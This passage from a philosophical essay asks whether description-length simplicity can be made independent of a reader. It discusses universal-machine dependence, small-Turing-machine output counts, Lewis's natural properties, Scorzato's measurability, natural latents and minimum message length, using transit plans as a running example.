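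By the same reasoning, no restricted class can be singled out as the natural one. If a class has a stationary distribution, renaming all of its outputs produces another class that also has one, with the same probabilities attached to the new names. Müller illustrates the problem with a box of gas. A physicist could record all the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the other way round, and in several data formats. Each scheme assigns different strings to the same physical states. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

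That general conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover only methods that treat a machine and its renamed version alike. Counting the entries in a machine's table usually treats them differently, because renaming the outputs usually takes extra entries. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Wallace's proposal. But the proposal depends on fixing a type of machine and a way of reading the tape, and Müller notes that there are also several inequivalent ways to read a tape.

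Some researchers now accept a reference language that is not neutral. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for people to converge on it. People could still write programs in their preferred languages by supplying interpreters as background information. This is a sensible way to make results comparable, but it replaces neutrality with a convention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses the Solomonoff prior to avoid an arbitrary choice of beliefs, acknowledges that this introduces an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. Its main theorem on the subject therefore holds for every such choice.

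As a general policy, *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine. This policy is good for theorems about long sequences, but it doesn't help a developer compare two finished transit plans, because either plan can rank first, depending on the universal machine.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

A more practical approach is to fix a type of machine, run every machine of a given small size on a blank tape, and count how often each string appears among those that halt. This relies on the coding theorem, which states that a string's complexity is close to the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random program prints it. A string that appears once in 1,024 halting runs would have a complexity of about 10 bits.

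Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues counted how often Turing machines with five states and two symbols output each string (*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, 2012). There are 22^10 such machines, or about 26.6 trillion, although symmetries and filters greatly reduced the number they had to run. They stopped each machine after 500 steps. When they let 12.3 billion machines run for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, so the cutoff probably loses little. The full calculation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

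The resulting order looks familiar. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the most frequent, the alternating string 0101010 is close behind, and 1110100 is in the least frequent group.

To check that the order was stable, Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared it with the output of the 11 billion four-state machines, which print 1,832 different strings. The frequencies from the smaller machines account for 99.23% of the variation in those from the larger ones. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order were identical, is 0.93.

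These figures compare Turing machines with slightly larger Turing machines, so they test the effect of a machine's size, not its type. Some of the agreement also comes from the setup, because every collection includes each machine's mirror image, so a string is always as frequent as its reverse, and because short strings tend to be more frequent than long ones. Even so, 000100 and 101001 swap ranks when the machines have five states instead of four.

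Comparisons across types of machine are more relevant, but their results are less tidy. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) compares the outputs of 4,096 two-state Turing machines with those of the 256 elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009) adds tag systems, which repeatedly remove symbols from the front of a string and attach others to the end. There is no standard way to list tag systems, so the experimenters drew 2,000 of them at random.

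*Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports that in early work "reasonable" formalisms gave results that correlated "at various degrees of confidence" and were close to intuition, but it still treats robustness to the choice of formalism as an open question. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) reports that, among machines too weak to be universal, algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the bias towards simple outputs even in the weakest.

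Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) report a less favourable result in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*. They found that the output frequencies of IMP2, a high-level programming language, do not always correlate with those from lower-level machines, and they suggest that some languages may need a larger set of programs before the frequencies converge. That may be right, but the disagreement involves the kind of language that matters most, since a developer would more likely measure outputs in something like IMP2 than in Turing machine tables.

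In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) objects to the method itself. The coding theorem holds only up to a constant, and the standard proof makes that constant much larger than 100 bits because it must include a machine to decode a complicated code. The complexities estimated in the experiments are mostly far smaller than that. For example, the frequencies that Soler-Toscano and colleagues give for 10111011, 10111101 and 10110000 correspond to about 21.0, 20.8 and 21.4 bits. An error of more than 100 bits could easily hide these differences of less than one bit. Vitányi concludes that the approach is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

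Supporters accept part of this. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) concedes that the constant returns when frequencies are converted into complexities, but points out that no other method existed for such short strings. The frequencies are also facts about small machines whether or not they approximate Kolmogorov complexity, so a developer could adopt them as a measure of simplicity, but would then need another reason to call that measure neutral.

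### Neutrality or shared taste

Agreement between formalisms could be a reason to think that mathematics picks out a neutral language if the formalisms were independent, but they share a human origin. Turing argued that his machine could carry out anything a human computer, then a person who did calculations, could do by a fixed procedure (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). People also invented cellular automata and tag systems, and researchers study them partly because their rules are short and easy to state. If closeness to intuition helps decide which formalisms count as reasonable, then it is partly circular to use the agreement of reasonable formalisms with intuition as evidence of neutrality.

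Human taste is probably not the only reason 0000000 counts as simpler than 1110100 in so many systems. Another plausible reason is that a machine with a small table has to reuse the same few entries, which tends to produce repetition whoever wrote the table.

A stricter test would include formalisms that nobody finds reasonable. Someone could make one by passing every output of the five-state machines through a fixed scrambling rule. It would have the same computing power but would rank strings in a completely different order. Researchers would leave it out because the scrambling counts as extra machinery when they measure it in ordinary formalisms. They could instead draw formalisms at random, but they would then need to assign probabilities to the formalisms, which is the problem Müller could not solve for machines.

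In the experiments, strongly patterned strings come out as simple in several languages with short rules, and this agreement probably reflects more than shared taste. But the experiments don't identify a neutral language for comparing strings of similar complexity, where even four-state and five-state Turing machines can give different results.

### Whether people could read the result

A neutral language would also be an odd choice for a developer who wants readable outputs. If the language was chosen without regard to readers, there is no particular reason to expect that what is short in it will be clear to them. On Wallace's simplest machine, an output that uses addition needs hundreds of bits to define it, even though every reader already knows it, while a trick that happens to suit the machine's table may need only a few.

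Very short descriptions can be hard to follow. Soler-Toscano and colleagues mention a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then halts. Its table has ten entries and takes about 45 bits, less than six letters of ordinary text, but few people could tell from the table that the machine ever halts. Wolfram's single axiom for Boolean algebra is also very short and hard to follow.

Longer outputs should do somewhat better, because a definition adds to the length only once, as exclusive-or did for parity. A long engineering design written for Wallace's machine would almost certainly define addition near the beginning and then use it by name. A bare language can therefore lead to familiar concepts when they save enough space. How often it does so depends on whether the definitions that save space are ones people already have, which depends as much on the problems the system works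 on as on the machine.

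## The view that the world supplies the right vocabulary

If the definitions that save space depend on the problems a system works on, some vocabularies may suit the world better than others. Physicists can state many laws briefly because they have a word for electric charge, and that seems to be a fact about electricity more than about physicists. Defenders of this view have looked for the right vocabulary in properties that are distinct in nature, however people classify them, in the limits of what anyone can measure, and in conditions under which different learners must share concepts.

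### Everything is F

The philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain why some regularities are laws of nature and others are accidents. Perhaps the universe contains no mile-wide spheres of gold or uranium. Only the regularity about uranium seems to be a law or to follow from one. Lewis proposed that the laws are the regularities that belong to the best system of true statements about the universe. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength, which is the amount of information it gives.

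Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, illustrate the contest with a universe of charged particles and an electromagnetic field. A list of the particles and field values at every point is as strong as possible but extremely long. "Things exist" is short but gives almost no information. Maxwell's equations and the law for the force on a charge are far shorter than the list and far stronger than "things exist", so they offer the best balance of brevity and strength.

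We can add a predicate F that is true of everything in the actual universe and of nothing in any other possible universe. The sentence "everything is F" is then true only in the actual universe, so it implies every fact on the list. At three words, it is also shorter than Maxwell's equations, and it implies more than they do. Lewis raised this problem in 1983. The new word already contains the whole answer, like the machine with plan B stored inside it.

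Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, points out that Lewis's statement of the argument conflates two definitions of F. Lewis first defines F as true of all and only the things in worlds where some theory S holds. If S is Maxwell's theory, "everything is F" is true in every universe that obeys Maxwell's equations, so it doesn't specify where any particle is. Lewis then claims that the sentence implies all truths, which requires an F that applies only to things in the actual universe.

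Lewis concludes that every regularity would then count as a law, and that this "must be wrong". Chen disagrees, because a universe's laws could permit exactly one history. In one of Chen's examples, matter fills the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that comes from repeating the rule z² + c. That rule settles where all the matter is, so every regularity in this universe follows from its law, and there is nothing wrong with that. Chen instead finds it absurd that, if F is available, every universe has laws that permit only one history.

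Lewis's first definition is enough to undermine a rule of brevity. Such a rule compares theories by length, and a predicate that picks out the worlds where S holds lets us state any theory S in three words without making it stronger.

### Natural properties and their price

Lewis's remedy is to let the axioms of competing systems refer only to *perfectly natural* properties, the ones that make for real similarity between things. Mass, charge and spacetime location are standard examples. Chen and Goldstein contrast having negative charge with the less natural property of "having negative charge or being the Eiffel Tower". Two things can both be F without having anything in common except the universe they are in, so F isn't perfectly natural and "everything is F" can't be an axiom.

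This excludes F, but it doesn't help much with a transit plan, because being a bus stop isn't a perfectly natural property either. A plan written in terms of masses, charges and positions would be too long for anyone to read. The list of natural properties also doesn't settle the logical vocabulary. Two physicists could agree on every natural property and still disagree about whether exclusive-or is a primitive, and so about how long a description of parity is.

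Chen and Goldstein report a more flexible proposal by Hicks and Schaffer, who would count the naturalness of a system's terms as one virtue among others, alongside simplicity and strength. Laws could then mention useful properties that aren't fundamental, such as entropy. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give naturalness. Suppose a plan of 300 symbols uses only fairly natural terms, while a rival of 290 symbols also uses one much less natural term. The rival wins only if the penalty for that term is less than ten symbols. Lewis suggested elsewhere that a property is less natural the longer its definition in perfectly natural terms. That would set the penalty, but it would be measured in the language of fundamental physics, where the definition of a single everyday term could outweigh every other difference between two plans.

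In an account published in 2009, the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender gave up the search for a privileged list of basic terms. They held that a system is best only relative to a chosen set of terms. Biologists can have laws about genes and economists laws about prices without first showing that either term is natural. Once the terms are fixed, the facts determine which system is best. "Everything is F" is then a law relative to a vocabulary that contains F, but no science has any use for that vocabulary.

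This works much like conditional complexity, with the chosen vocabulary as an extra input whose length isn't counted, and the choice now depends on what people want to investigate. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2023) lists Callender among the defenders of pragmatic accounts, on which laws are not entirely independent of minds. Chen suggests that such accounts select the system that is "best for us".

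Lewis worried that the original account might have the same problem, because the standards of simplicity could depend on how people think. The laws would then change if people's ways of thinking changed, a position Lewis called "ratbag idealism". Lewis hoped that one system would be far better than its rivals by any reasonable standard. That is plausible when comparing Maxwell's equations with a list of every field value in the universe, but there is no reason to expect it when comparing two transit plans of similar length. Chen defends simplicity as a basic guide to finding the laws, but argues that the principle has to stay vague in general and can become precise only within particular fields.

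### Measuring a chaotic billiard ball

Naturalness may also be the wrong test, because scientists keep introducing concepts that look unnatural at first, such as quarks and Einstein's concept of time. Scorzato (2012) raises this objection in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science* and proposes measurability instead. A theory's length then includes both its principles and the definitions that connect them to measurable quantities. Someone can invent a language that replaces all of a theory's principles with the single character Σ. But scientists who use it must still be able to tell by observation whether Σ holds, and nobody has shown that this is always possible.

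Scorzato's main example is a ball on a frictionless billiard table shaped like a mushroom, with a curved cap above a rectangular stem. An observer can measure position to a millimetre and time to a tenth of a second. In the usual language, the laws of motion take about 35 characters, plus a few for the shape of the table. The theory needs only one basic measurement, a check on whether the ball has a certain position and momentum at a certain time. The laws are the same at all times, so this measurement is enough to define the others.

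Another choice of coordinates makes the theory much shorter. We can label each later state of the ball with the position and momentum the ball had at a chosen starting time. This label never changes as the ball moves, so the entire law is "the label is constant".

To use this law, an observer has to connect the labels to measurements, for example by still measuring ordinary positions and defining them in terms of the labels. The definition has to account for each bounce of the ball, and Scorzato argues that it therefore grows without limit as time passes. A single general definition that applies the usual laws of motion for any length of time seems to avoid this growth, but it would contain those laws, so the theory would be no shorter than before.

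The other way is to measure the labels directly, but chaos prevents this. In a simpler chaotic system, for example, a point sits on a line one metre long. Every second, its distance from the left end doubles, less a metre whenever the result is a metre or more. After ten seconds, an observer who knows the point's position to within a millimetre can't tell which of 1,024 separate intervals it started in, each about a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

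On the mushroom table, a small range of labels likewise soon corresponds to many tiny, scattered ranges of position. Scorzato requires a measurement to give a single connected range. If a record gives the temperature of a gas as either 29.31 °C or 32.05 °C, we conclude that somebody made a mistake and measure again. Introducing new labels every few bounces doesn't help, because each new set needs its own basic measurement, and the theory ends up with about as many basic measurements as data.

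A better instrument only postpones the difficulty. In the doubling example, a thousandfold improvement in precision gains about ten seconds. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on the limits of human eyesight, which is the argument's best evidence that the world itself can rule out a vocabulary.

### Odd vocabularies that pass the test

The argument doesn't exclude grue. Anyone can check whether an emerald is grue by looking at its colour and the date, so "all emeralds are grue" is both short and measurable. Scorzato accepts this and says the same of fitting curves to data, where a change of variables can make a complicated curve look simple. Scorzato replies that these toy theories have very few consequences, and that brevity and measurement conflict only in richer ones. Even a theory of an idealised solar system may not be rich enough, because the regular orbits might allow a very concise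 version of Ptolemy's astronomy.

A transit plan seems closer to the emeralds than to the billiard ball. It is a finite list of routes and times, and an inspector could check a city's network against it. A language with a single word for the whole plan would therefore pass the test, and the plan would have length 1 in that language.

Ruling out trivial languages also doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones rank theories in the same order. Scorzato leaves that question open but expects broad agreement, because scientists usually compare theories that share most of their assumptions. For example, classical relativity and special relativity can differ by one postulate. The classical theory holds that intervals of time and space are the same in all inertial frames, while Einstein's holds that the speed of light is the same. The two postulates are about equally long, so adding assumptions to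 correct the classical theory's wrong predictions would make it the longer theory. This example is convincing, but it doesn't settle how close competitors would rank.

### The person who recognises the measurement

Scorzato uses *prototypes* to explain how words connect to observations. These are "subjective examples that a person bears in mind" as typical of a concept. The person decides whether something is an instance of the concept by comparing it with these examples. So the definition of length, which was supposed to avoid depending on a reader, depends on a person's ability to recognise instances of a concept.

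Scorzato replies that people can align their prototypes by pointing at examples and naming them. Modern theories also reduce their basic measurements to things that nearly everyone sees the same way, such as digits on a display. The assumption that perception works similarly in different people then becomes part of the theory and adds to its length.

This kind of reader needs to know very little. Telling a 0 from a 1 requires no opinion about good transit plans, and a camera with simple software could do it. In the billiard example, who or what takes the measurement hardly matters, because any instrument of finite precision would eventually fail.

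Human perception matters more when Scorzato extends the argument to neural networks in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024). A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs can have a very large number of parameters. Its last layer in effect gives each picture a number, from 0 for a confident "cat" to 1 for a confident "dog". In a language with that number as a primitive, the network has only one parameter, the threshold of 1/2. Scorzato argues that the number is not measurable, because of adversarial examples. People can't distinguish these pictures from correctly classified ones, but the network misclassifies them, often with more than 99% confidence. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity can't jump from one extreme to the other between pictures that look the same.

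The argument treats two pictures as the same if people can't see a difference between them. A computer can read the exact pixel values of a digital picture and always calculate the number from them, so the one-parameter description is measurable for a computer. If the pictures come from a noisy camera, the computer may not be able to get exact values and the argument may work again, but then it depends on the quality of the camera.

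Scorzato defines a model's *epistemic complexity* as the length of its shortest formulation in any language, provided that the formulation includes the necessary links to measurable quantities, and calls the result language-independent. This is true in one sense, because a minimum over all languages doesn't require anyone to pick one. But the minimum depends on which languages qualify, and in the example of cats and dogs, that depends on human sensitivity. Scorzato also acknowledges that the argument rules out only one easy, very concise description of the network, and that a better one might exist. For practical estimates, Scorzato uses the language in which scientists originally formulated a model, which is sensible but makes the working reference language a human one.

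### Concepts that two agents must share

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when two agents with different concepts can be sure of translating between those concepts. The agents, Alice and Bob, make the same probabilistic predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain those predictions with different *latents*, which are quantities in a model that are not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin.

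A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if, once its value is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. A latent is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Either region is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the other.

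The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, divide the observations into these two parts in the same way, and both use latents that mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, because learning one would reveal the other. So Alice's latent has only one possible value once Bob's is fixed. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, because once X₁ is known there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both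 cases, it can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

Parity is an example of a primitive that is worth naming in some worlds and not in others. Suppose two rooms have eight switches each, and a caretaker sets them at random, except that the number of switches turned on is odd in both rooms or even in both. The parity of a room's switches is then a natural latent, because it can be worked out from either room and the rooms are otherwise independent. If the caretaker instead ensures only that all eight switches are on in both rooms or in neither, the natural latent is the AND of the eight switches. Whatever language they started with, agents who learned about the first pair of rooms would have a good reason to name parity, while agents who learned about the second pair would not.

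The theorem allows small errors in the two conditions. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another thousand flips. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The two batches usually have the same majority, so the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

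Not every pair of observations has a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either bit alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree. Readers may also care about things that no observation fully determines, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those.

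### Approximate agreement and missing codes

The theorems depend more strictly on the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they can fail when the predictions agree only approximately.

For example, suppose that X₁ and X₂ are random strings of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the second is a copy of the first, Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^(−50). Whichever of them is right, the other's predictions incur an extra penalty of only about 50 bits. But Alice's latent is the shared string, which contains a million bits of information. Bob can use a constant, which mediates almost perfectly under his own beliefs, so nobody could recover Alice's latent from his.

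*Natural Latents* also refers to a version based on Solomonoff's approach that does tolerate approximate agreement. That version replaces probabilities with program lengths, so its guarantees include translation constants. Another gap concerns the weaker kind of natural latent discussed in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, for which Bob's concept determines only the probabilities of the values of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a latent of the stronger kind exists whenever one of the weaker kind does, even when the conditions hold only approximately. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof and now describe the problem as open.

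A more serious limitation for a rule of brevity is that the theorem identifies information but does not specify how to encode it. If X₁ and X₂ contain copies of the same eight random bits, those eight bits are a natural latent. A version that replaces the last bit with the parity of all eight is also a natural latent, because each version determines the other. The parity has a much shorter description in the second version, so Alice and Bob could share all their natural latents and still disagree about which of two descriptions is shorter.

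The theorem also doesn't limit how difficult the translation can be. Bob could store the temperature in encrypted form, and Alice's concept would still be a function of his, even if nobody could compute it without the key. A developer who wants readable output needs a translation that someone can carry out.

The evidence that real learners converge on the same concepts is still indirect. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise, and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks. They conclude that convergence is largely the default. But most of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, which could explain why they share concepts. The post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the broader hypothesis that a wide variety of minds will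 converge on the same abstractions.

Networks trained on data that humans did not select would provide a better test. But Wentworth and Lorell warn in the discussion of *Natural Latents* that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". The 2025 update to *The Plan*, which describes their research programme, proposes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems instead.

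### What a reader-free rule would require

A follower of Lewis who wants a rule of brevity that doesn't depend on the reader would need a list of natural properties that covers proofs and plans as well as particles, and a way to discover it without relying on human judgments of simplicity. Avoiding those judgments is hard even in physics. Physicists identify fundamental properties largely by finding the ones that appear in their best laws, and they use simplicity to decide which laws are best, so using those properties to define simplicity is circular. The circle may be harmless if physicists with very different starting vocabularies would arrive at the same properties, but that needs separate evidence.

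Scorzato's approach would need a standard of measurement that mentions only instruments, and a proof that close competitors rank in the same order in every language that meets it. It would also have to cover finished objects such as proofs. A proof makes no predictions about the physical world, so measurability can't be used to decide whether a lemma deserves a name.

Natural latents come closest to supplying a vocabulary, since a developer could in principle calculate them from data. The developer would still have to justify how the data are divided into parts, and would need a rule for encoding each latent that doesn't depend on what people find convenient. In mathematics it isn't clear what the observations would be, although one could instead check whether AI provers independently arrive at the same definitions. Transit planning is an easier case. Passenger counts at distant stations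 might share latents such as the time of day or the start of the school holidays, and a planning system could name these without input from the people who read its plans. The resulting vocabulary would still contain a good deal of information about the passengers, even if it didn't depend on the reader.

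## The view that every description length has a reader built in

A planning system can name a pattern it finds in passenger counts, but the name shortens a plan only for a reader who already knows what it stands for. Defenders of the fourth position start from this dependence. They hold that a reference language always describes a receiver, the person or machine that decodes the description, because lengths in the language reflect what that receiver already has and treats as likely.

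### A message in two parts

The clearest version of this idea is *minimum message length*, a method of statistical inference that Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. Wallace explains it with a sender who knows some background and some data, and a receiver who knows only the background. The sender passes on every detail of the data in a two-part message, first stating a hypothesis and then giving the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total message. It counts as an explanation only if that message is shorter than the original record of the data.

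The length of the message in bits is

−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H)

where P(H) is the receiver's prior probability for the hypothesis H, and P(D|H) is the probability of the data D if H is true. A probability of 1/1,024 adds ten bits to the message.

*MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* (Dowe, 2010) shows that the shortest message always contains the most probable hypothesis. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of H given the data is P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D). Since P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, the most probable one has the largest P(H) × P(D|H). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, the message length, which is smallest when the product is largest. Dowe says that Wallace had been arguing for the Bayesian method and Boulton for the shortest message before they found that the two were equivalent.

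In *Occam's Razor* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a sequence of twenty coin tosses, HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, in which each run of heads is one longer than the last. If the coin is fair, the sequence has probability 2^(−20), so the second part of the message takes 20 bits. If a rule of growing runs produced the sequence, the second part takes no bits. Suppose two receivers give the fair coin a probability of 1/2, but the first gives the growing-runs rule 1/1,024 and the second gives it 2^(−25).

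| Receiver | Hypothesis | First part | Second part | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fair coin | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| First | Growing runs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | Fair coin | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Second | Growing runs | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first receiver should accept the growing runs and the second should stay with the fair coin. They saw the same tosses, and the second part of each message is the same for both, so only their earlier beliefs differ.

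### Reading the receiver off the lengths

Conversely, the lengths in any language determine a prior, as the choice of a universal machine does. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, call a language efficient if the length of each theory is about the negative logarithm of "the prior probability that we will wish to specify" it. Anyone who uses the language therefore accepts a set of possible theories and a probability for each.

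A language can't avoid this by making everything short. If no complete message is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Four messages can have two bits each, but shortening one to a single bit leaves room for the others to have two, three and three bits.

Dowe shows that the average message is shortest when the lengths match the actual probabilities. If the four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a code with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 averages 1.75 bits, while the same lengths in reverse order average 2.625. Designing a language with short descriptions for bus routes and long ones for tram lines therefore amounts to assuming that its users will describe bus routes more often.

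The receiver's prior expectations can decide close cases. Wallace and Georgeff fit straight lines to a scatter of points that takes 317.7 bits to list. The best message with one line takes 294.9 bits and the best with two takes 298.7, so their method chooses one line. They treat every number of lines as equally easy to state. A receiver who considered two lines fifteen times as likely as one before seeing the points would choose two.

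### The educated machine

In Wallace's account, the receiver can also be a universal machine. The first part of the message is then a program for decoding the second part. Wallace's example uses measurements of mass, acceleration and force for many small objects, with Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) as the hypothesis. The program reads a mass and an acceleration, multiplies them, and adds a small correction for measurement error to get the force, so the sender no longer has to give each force in full.

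Suppose that each quantity takes 10 bits and each correction takes 3. The law then reduces a measurement from 30 bits to 23. Suppose also that the program takes 50 bits on a machine with a built-in routine for multiplication and 450 bits on a machine without one. For fifty measurements, the lengths are:

| | Multiplication built in | Multiplication not built in |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 50 | 450 |
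| Measurements, using the law | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Total message | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Measurements, listed in full | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Newton's law explains the data on the first machine, but on the second, the message that states the law is longer than a plain list of the data, and it would take 65 measurements to make it shorter.

People who keep sending the same routine at the start of their messages eventually build a machine that already contains it. They might build in multiplication first, then division, sines and linked lists. Wallace calls a machine with many such routines "educated". In the example, building in multiplication shortens the statement of Newton's law by 400 bits, which multiplies the law's prior weight by 2^400. Wallace notes that sending the routines to a simple machine as input would have the same effect as building them in, except that the machine would run more slowly.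 In much the same way, a Lean proof can be shorter when its receiver already has Mathlib.

Wallace also applies this to people. A physicist's best explanation of some data could be "totally unintelligible" to a hunter-gatherer, who might need a weaker explanation in other terms or might find the data inexplicable. With enough data, it would be worth teaching the hunter-gatherer all the laws of physics first, but with less data, the hunter-gatherer lacks the necessary prior beliefs, "or prior language, it's the same thing".

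But the physicist and the hunter-gatherer live in the same world and have the same kind of brain. They differ in what they have learned, so the example links a language to its receiver's education, which is a weaker claim than linking it to human psychology. The example also blurs the difference between decoding and understanding. Wallace says a machine has understood a message if it prints the right data. Someone who followed the multiplication routine by rote would pass that test without knowing what a force is.

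### Words with a history

Goodman's solution to the problem of grue relies on how a whole community has used its words in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a predicate is *entrenched* if people have often used it to extend observations to new cases. Uses of other words for the same things also count, so French predictions about what is "vert" help to entrench "green". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the observations equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so the green hypothesis wins. If neither predicate is better entrenched, neither hypothesis is acceptable for prediction. A new term can inherit entrenchment from an older one.

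Entrenchment is easy to convert into description length by giving frequently used words short codes. If people have used "green" in 1,023 out of 1,024 colour predictions and "grue" in the remaining one, "green" takes about 0.001 bits and "grue" takes 10, so the two hypotheses no longer have equal lengths.

The receiver is clearly human here, because the lengths come from a record of what people have said. Goodman aimed to describe how people choose predicates, without justifying the choice more deeply. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would get the opposite ranking from the same rule. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that the theory does not solve the problem.

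The record of use might reflect the world if people have dropped the predicates that led to false predictions. A reader's comment on *Occam's Razor* suggests how this could count against grue. Suppose ten people each predict that gravity will reverse in a different month. After nine failures, most of us would ignore the tenth prediction because it is of the same type. Similarly, countless predicates with past dates, such as "green before 2000 and blue afterwards", have already failed for emeralds, so perhaps we should expect grue to fail too.

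But which predicates belong to the same type depends on the language. In English, the refuted predicate and grue both involve a change of colour, while green doesn't. In a language whose basic colour words are grue and bleen, the refuted predicate is grue until 2000, bleen until 2030 and grue again after that, while green is grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. A speaker of that language could therefore group green with the refuted predicate, since both involve a change, and treat grue as constant.

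### The lady down the street

The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." Yudkowsky replies that the sentence is short only because the listener "has already stored the complexity" in words like "witch". Replacing the whole sentence with "Fnord!" would only move its length into the definition of "Fnord!", and "witch" also needs a definition, which the listener learned years ago.

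Yudkowsky's other example is the Norse explanation of lightning as the work of an angry god, Thor. Explaining Maxwell's equations to a person takes much longer than explaining Thor, because people have a built-in vocabulary for anger but not for calculus. But a computer program that simulates the equations is enormously easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind. This example is better evidence than Wallace's hunter-gatherer that the language has a human reader built in, because people's grasp of anger depends on the kind of brain they have as well as on what they have learned.

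Nobody has written a program for Thor, so the comparison is a guess, though probably a good one. One commenter on the essay says that if intelligence has a simple mathematical key, a program for an intelligent god might not be much longer than one for the known laws of physics. Another replies that the program would also have to specify a god who wanted the world to behave as if the laws of electromagnetism held, which could make it much longer.

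Yudkowsky's essay measures simplicity by the length of computer programs, treats a change of machine as a constant penalty, and does not conclude that simplicity is relative to a reader. It also argues that witchcraft is a poor explanation even for a listener who already knows the word. To explain the sequence 0101010101, the sender has to say that the lady is a witch and that she made the sequence come out as 0101010101. The accusation makes the message longer, because the sender still has to spell out the whole sequence. One reader objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a regular sequence than a random one, so the accusation should shorten the message a little. Yudkowsky answered that the sender could then leave out the witch and send only the rule that favours regular sequences.

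This is a good answer when the receiver has to recover the data exactly. It works less well for plans and designs, where the sender may be willing to leave details to the receiver. An experienced planner can turn a short instruction like "Put the stops where people would feel safe waiting at night" into a list of street corners. To decode it, a machine would need a lot of information about what makes people feel safe.

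### A brain as the reference machine

In 2018 someone asked on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, whether the reference machine could be a human brain. The machine would simulate a person in an empty room with an endless notebook and no time limit. Its input would be a string of instructions in English, and its output would be whatever the person wrote down in an agreed code. The sentence about the witch would then be one of the shortest hypotheses available.

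A person who can follow the instruction to run whatever program comes next, and who never dies or makes a mistake, fits the definition of a universal machine, because such a person can imitate any computer. One of Wallace's listeners proposed that people, rather than some Turing machine, should be the measure of all things. Wallace answered that there was no strong argument that human thought goes beyond what a Turing machine can do.

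The invariance theorem therefore applies to the brain, but the translation constant is much larger in one direction than in the other. The person needs only a brief instruction to run a program in a programming language they know. An ordinary computer needs a simulation of the person to follow the English instructions, and that simulation would almost certainly be far longer than any transit plan. With a constant that large, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person and the computer will agree on which of two ordinary-length plans is shorter.

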